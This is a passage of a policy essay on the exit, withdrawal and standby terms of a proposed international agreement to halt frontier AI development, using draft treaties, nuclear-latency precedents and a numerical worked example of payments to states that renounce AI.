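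*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has similar exit terms but gives an international agency control of a withdrawing state's chips. A council of 15 members with one vote each would oversee the agency. This arrangement would be somewhat safer for a small state than relying on the two leading powers. The draft also makes permission to buy chipmaking equipment depend partly on the risk that the buyer will later withdraw.

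Critics have called the draft's exit terms unfinished and asked why a superpower would give an international body power that it could never take back. One of the draft's authors replied that the team lacked expertise on withdrawal, had little confidence in the terms and expected a lot of negotiation over them. But the author thought leaving would be unattractive whatever the terms said, because world leaders who feared superintelligence enough to sign would also deny chips to outsiders and might disrupt their AI work.

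MIRI makes a similar argument in answering the objection that a halt would fail if some countries stayed outside. It says departing states pose an outsized risk because the coalition would probably include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware. It cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how to deal with such states. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem that North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions.

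These replies explain why states might stay in the agreement, but staying would not ensure that they received the promised benefits. A state that would lose too much by leaving has to accept whatever access the coalition offers. This is a serious problem for a state that joined in return for chips and money, and a smaller one for a state that joined because it feared superintelligence, since the halt is most of what it wanted.

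### When the limits should end

The July 2026 workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, examines when an agreement should relax its limits on training. Finke reviewed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most describe how a single dissatisfied party can leave, sometimes with restrictions. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, for example, does not let a party leave during an armed conflict.

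Finke then rated seven possible conditions for relaxing the limits. One criterion was accuracy, meaning that a condition reflects the real danger from AI even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. Another was verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell when the condition has been met. The ratings also covered how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind and how well the condition has worked in earlier treaties.

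| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | State's freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limits | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
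| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parties settle the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one author's qualitative judgements, and no condition scores well on everything. Finke gives most weight to accuracy, followed by the state's freedom, and recommends a combination. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

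The four-month notice period is based on construction times. The fastest builder of a frontier data centre took around four months, so if an outsider started building one, a party that gave notice at once would be free of the limits by the time the data centre opened. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and Nau.

The five-year term might help a renouncing state more than the withdrawal clause would, because the supplier would need the state's consent at each renewal. But a state that needs eight years to restart frontier AI development would have little bargaining power when the term ended.

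Finke studies safety limits, so none of the seven conditions concerns undelivered benefits. The paper also advises against a withdrawal clause if no outside country has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. A renouncing state should be wary of that advice, because it would have no right to leave when it also had no other supplier. But Finke gives suppliers a reason to accept exit rights. A state that has given up too much freedom is more likely to violate the agreement, and a hidden laboratory is harder to deal with than an announced withdrawal.

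### A programme on standby

A renouncing state could keep part of its programme on standby. In the worked example, if this cut the restart time from eight years to three, the largest credible payment would rise from 25.8 to 43.7. The promised 40 would then be credible without the bond of 142 that an eight-year restart required. The state could spend up to 10 a year on standby and still be no worse off than under rivalry.

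Even with standby, the state would be tempted to accept a smaller payment. Rebuilding over three years, with no income in the meantime, is worth 21.9 a year to the state, compared with 12.9 if it takes eight. A supplier could therefore still cut the payment to 22 and expect the state to accept it. To refuse any payment below 30, the state would need a reserve of 81, about half the 171 it would need without standby.

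Chips are the easiest part to store. The earlier MIRI draft requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, and inspectors or other approved methods continually confirm that they stay off. A state's standby programme could keep a reserve of chips in the same way, with seals that raise an alarm if broken. But if chips lose a quarter of their value each year, a reserve would be worth 42 percent of its original value after three years and 10 percent after eight, so the agreement would have to let the state replace old chips with newer ones.

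The state could also store the weights of its best model in an encrypted file, with inspectors controlling access. If it restarted, the state would not have to repeat its last large training run, but the weights, like the chips, would become outdated if a laboratory elsewhere kept developing frontier AI.

Keeping skilled staff is harder, because they could not practise the work they were being kept for. They could run existing models, test them for safety, or build specialised tools for medicine and industry. Some of those skills would carry over to a restarted programme, but the staff would gain no new experience of frontier training runs.

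Nuclear testing offers a precedent for keeping the ability to restart. When the United States accepted the 1963 test ban, its military chiefs insisted on keeping the weapons laboratories strong and being ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. After the country stopped underground tests in 1992, American policy required the laboratories to be able to resume them within two to three years. Scientists kept many of their skills by simulating explosions and maintaining the existing warheads. The United States spends billions of dollars a year on this work, and few states that give up frontier AI could match that spending.

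Keeping the ability to restart frontier AI development costs a state least when all other development has halted worldwide. If one laboratory continues to advance, the state must keep upgrading its reserve to prevent its restart time from growing.

### What nuclear latency has earned

A state has nuclear latency if it could build a bomb fairly quickly but has not built one. Japan is the standard example. It has a uranium enrichment plant, has extracted plutonium from spent fuel, and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb range from months to several years. Its nuclear programme is civilian, and IAEA inspectors monitor its nuclear material.

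In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe examines Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran to see whether such capability wins concessions. He concludes that it can, but that more capability does not always bring more leverage. A state needs enough for others to believe it could build a bomb. If it has too much, they stop believing its promise not to build one and see little point in offering concessions for that promise. Volpe places the most useful range around the point where a state becomes able to make the plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb.

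Japan's history gives this argument some support. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after winning inspection terms comparable to those of Western Europe. In 1977 the Carter administration wanted to stop a new Japanese plant from extracting plutonium, then agreed to let it operate within limits. It is hard to know how much latency contributed, because Japan was also a rich ally that hosted American bases, and Washington had other good reasons to keep it content.

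Iran's enrichment programme helped it win sanctions relief in 2015, but later gave its enemies a reason to bomb it. A standby AI programme in an allied country such as South Korea might get the kind of reception Japan has had. American officials would probably see one in China as more like Iran's.

A state could make its reserve of chips look less threatening by using them for ordinary work under inspection, much as Japan's nuclear plants have a civilian purpose. MIRI's draft agreement would allow this. Members that kept large clusters and trained people to run them would have some ability to restart frontier AI development while they stayed in the agreement, but would lose most of it if they left.

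### Why a way back alarms other states

A state that can restart frontier AI development after being cheated can also restart it in order to cheat. A short restart time gives the state leverage, but it also leaves other countries little time to react if the state decides to race. Inspectors can detect a restart by monitoring the seals, but if they report a broken seal promptly, the supplier also has more time to obstruct the restart.

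In the worked example, a standby programme cannot leave the supplier worse off than before the deal, because a restart returns both sides to rivalry. A real supplier might fear something worse, such as the state secretly taking the lead. If the standby programme added a yearly risk of the supplier losing everything, and ordinary rivalry carried no such risk, the supplier would prefer the deal to rivalry only when the added risk was below about 3.7 percent a year.

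People who think superintelligence could cause human extinction have a stronger objection. They think a restarted programme is just as dangerous even if the state was cheated, so the state should not have a legal right to restart. This is reasonable if they are right about the risk, but the state then needs some other protection for its benefits, such as a bond.

Standby programmes could also make each other less stable. If one country broke its seals, others might restart too for fear of being overtaken.

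### Exit only after proven non-delivery

One compromise would allow a state to restart only after an independent body confirmed that the supplier was withholding benefits. Other parties would promise not to obstruct an approved restart. A state that simply wanted to race would not have this protection.

Delay weakens this arrangement because any time the state must wait before rebuilding in effect adds to its restart time. With a three-year standby programme, Finke's four months' notice would reduce the largest lasting payment from 43.7 to 42.2. The 12-month wait in MIRI's draft would reduce it to 39.4, slightly too low to sustain the promised 40. If the body took two years to decide, it would fall to 35.4.

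MIRI's draft treaty requires a state accused of a violation to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The same deadlines could apply to complaints about late benefits. But disputes then go to the Executive Council, whose American and Chinese members might be judging their own failure to deliver. Complaints about benefits would therefore need a different judge.

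Both sides could also manipulate the trigger. A supplier could deliver just enough to avoid it, and a state that wanted to leave could reject deliveries and then complain that it had received nothing. Matching the remedy to the size of the breach might help. For a small shortfall, the state might be allowed to train models up to 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, which would be enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training but still below the frontier. If the supplier lost 10 a year as a result, starting after three years, this would deter cuts of up to 7.3. It would not deter a supplier from stopping a payment of 40, so serious breaches would still have to trigger the full right to restart.

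### Leaving as a group

Small states might have more leverage if they could leave together. Suppose that five states each receive 8 a year and would need three years to restart. One state alone could rebuild only a minor programme that would cost the supplier 5 a year, which is enough to support a payment of 3.6. Together, the five could build a programme that would cost the supplier 60 a year. That would support a total payment of 43.7, which covers the 40 they receive.

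The supplier's best response is to cheat only one of them. The other four would still receive 8 a year each. If they left, they would get nothing for three years, and even if the five then shared the 30 a year from rivalry equally, leaving would be worth only 4.4 a year to each. They would do better to stay unless they expected to be cheated next. The treaty could automatically release all five from their limits when one lost its benefits, but each would still have to choose to rebuild.

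Requiring a vote before any collective exit would make it harder for one reckless government to start a race, but it would also make it easier for the supplier to prevent exit. If six of nine renouncing states had to agree, the supplier could block exit by keeping four satisfied, even if it cheated the other five.

### Giving up the programme in stages

A state could also trade its programme away piece by piece, receiving benefits after each step. Scher and colleagues include a hypothetical six-stage path to their agreement, which begins with joint declarations and exchanges of information. Most of the early stages build trust and test verification. The parties would still accept the main restrictions together in the fourth stage, rather than through many small exchanges.

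With invented restart times, the worked example shows how far staged renunciation could go.

| After this step | Restart time | Largest payment that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop large training runs | 1 year | 54.0 |
| Seal the chips | 2 years | 48.6 |
| Release most of the research staff | 5 years | 35.4 |
| Hand over the chips | 8 years | 25.8 |
| Give up chipmaking equipment | 15 years | 12.4 |

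The supplier will keep paying 40 after the state seals its chips, but not after the state releases most of its researchers. To make the full 40 credible after the final step, the supplier would have to post a bond of 276 before the state took that step.

The last step is also the hardest. If the supplier fails to deliver after an earlier step, the state can refuse to take the next one, but after the last step it has nothing left to withhold. A state that expects to be cheated at that point will stop one step early, which makes the previous step the last. If both sides know the number of steps and have no other reason to cooperate, the exchange can unravel from the end, like the cash payments in Stafford and Trager's model, and may never begin. The supplier can prevent this by delivering the final benefit before the state takes the last step, in a form the supplier cannot take back.

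Rebels face a similar difficulty when they have to disarm to end a civil war. Barbara Walter found in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that negotiations usually failed unless an outside power guaranteed the two sides' safety. In Northern Ireland, the 1998 peace agreement set a target of two years for paramilitary groups to give up their weapons. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) took until 2005, and the delay repeatedly brought down the new power-sharing government. By the time the IRA disarmed, Britain had released most paramilitary prisoners and the IRA's political allies had served in government. These benefits would have been hard to reverse.

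A state with a frontier AI programme might reasonably go no further than sealing its chips, and keep its researchers on standby indefinitely. The supplier would have to accept that the state could become a rival in two years, and would probably demand inspections as long as the payments continued.
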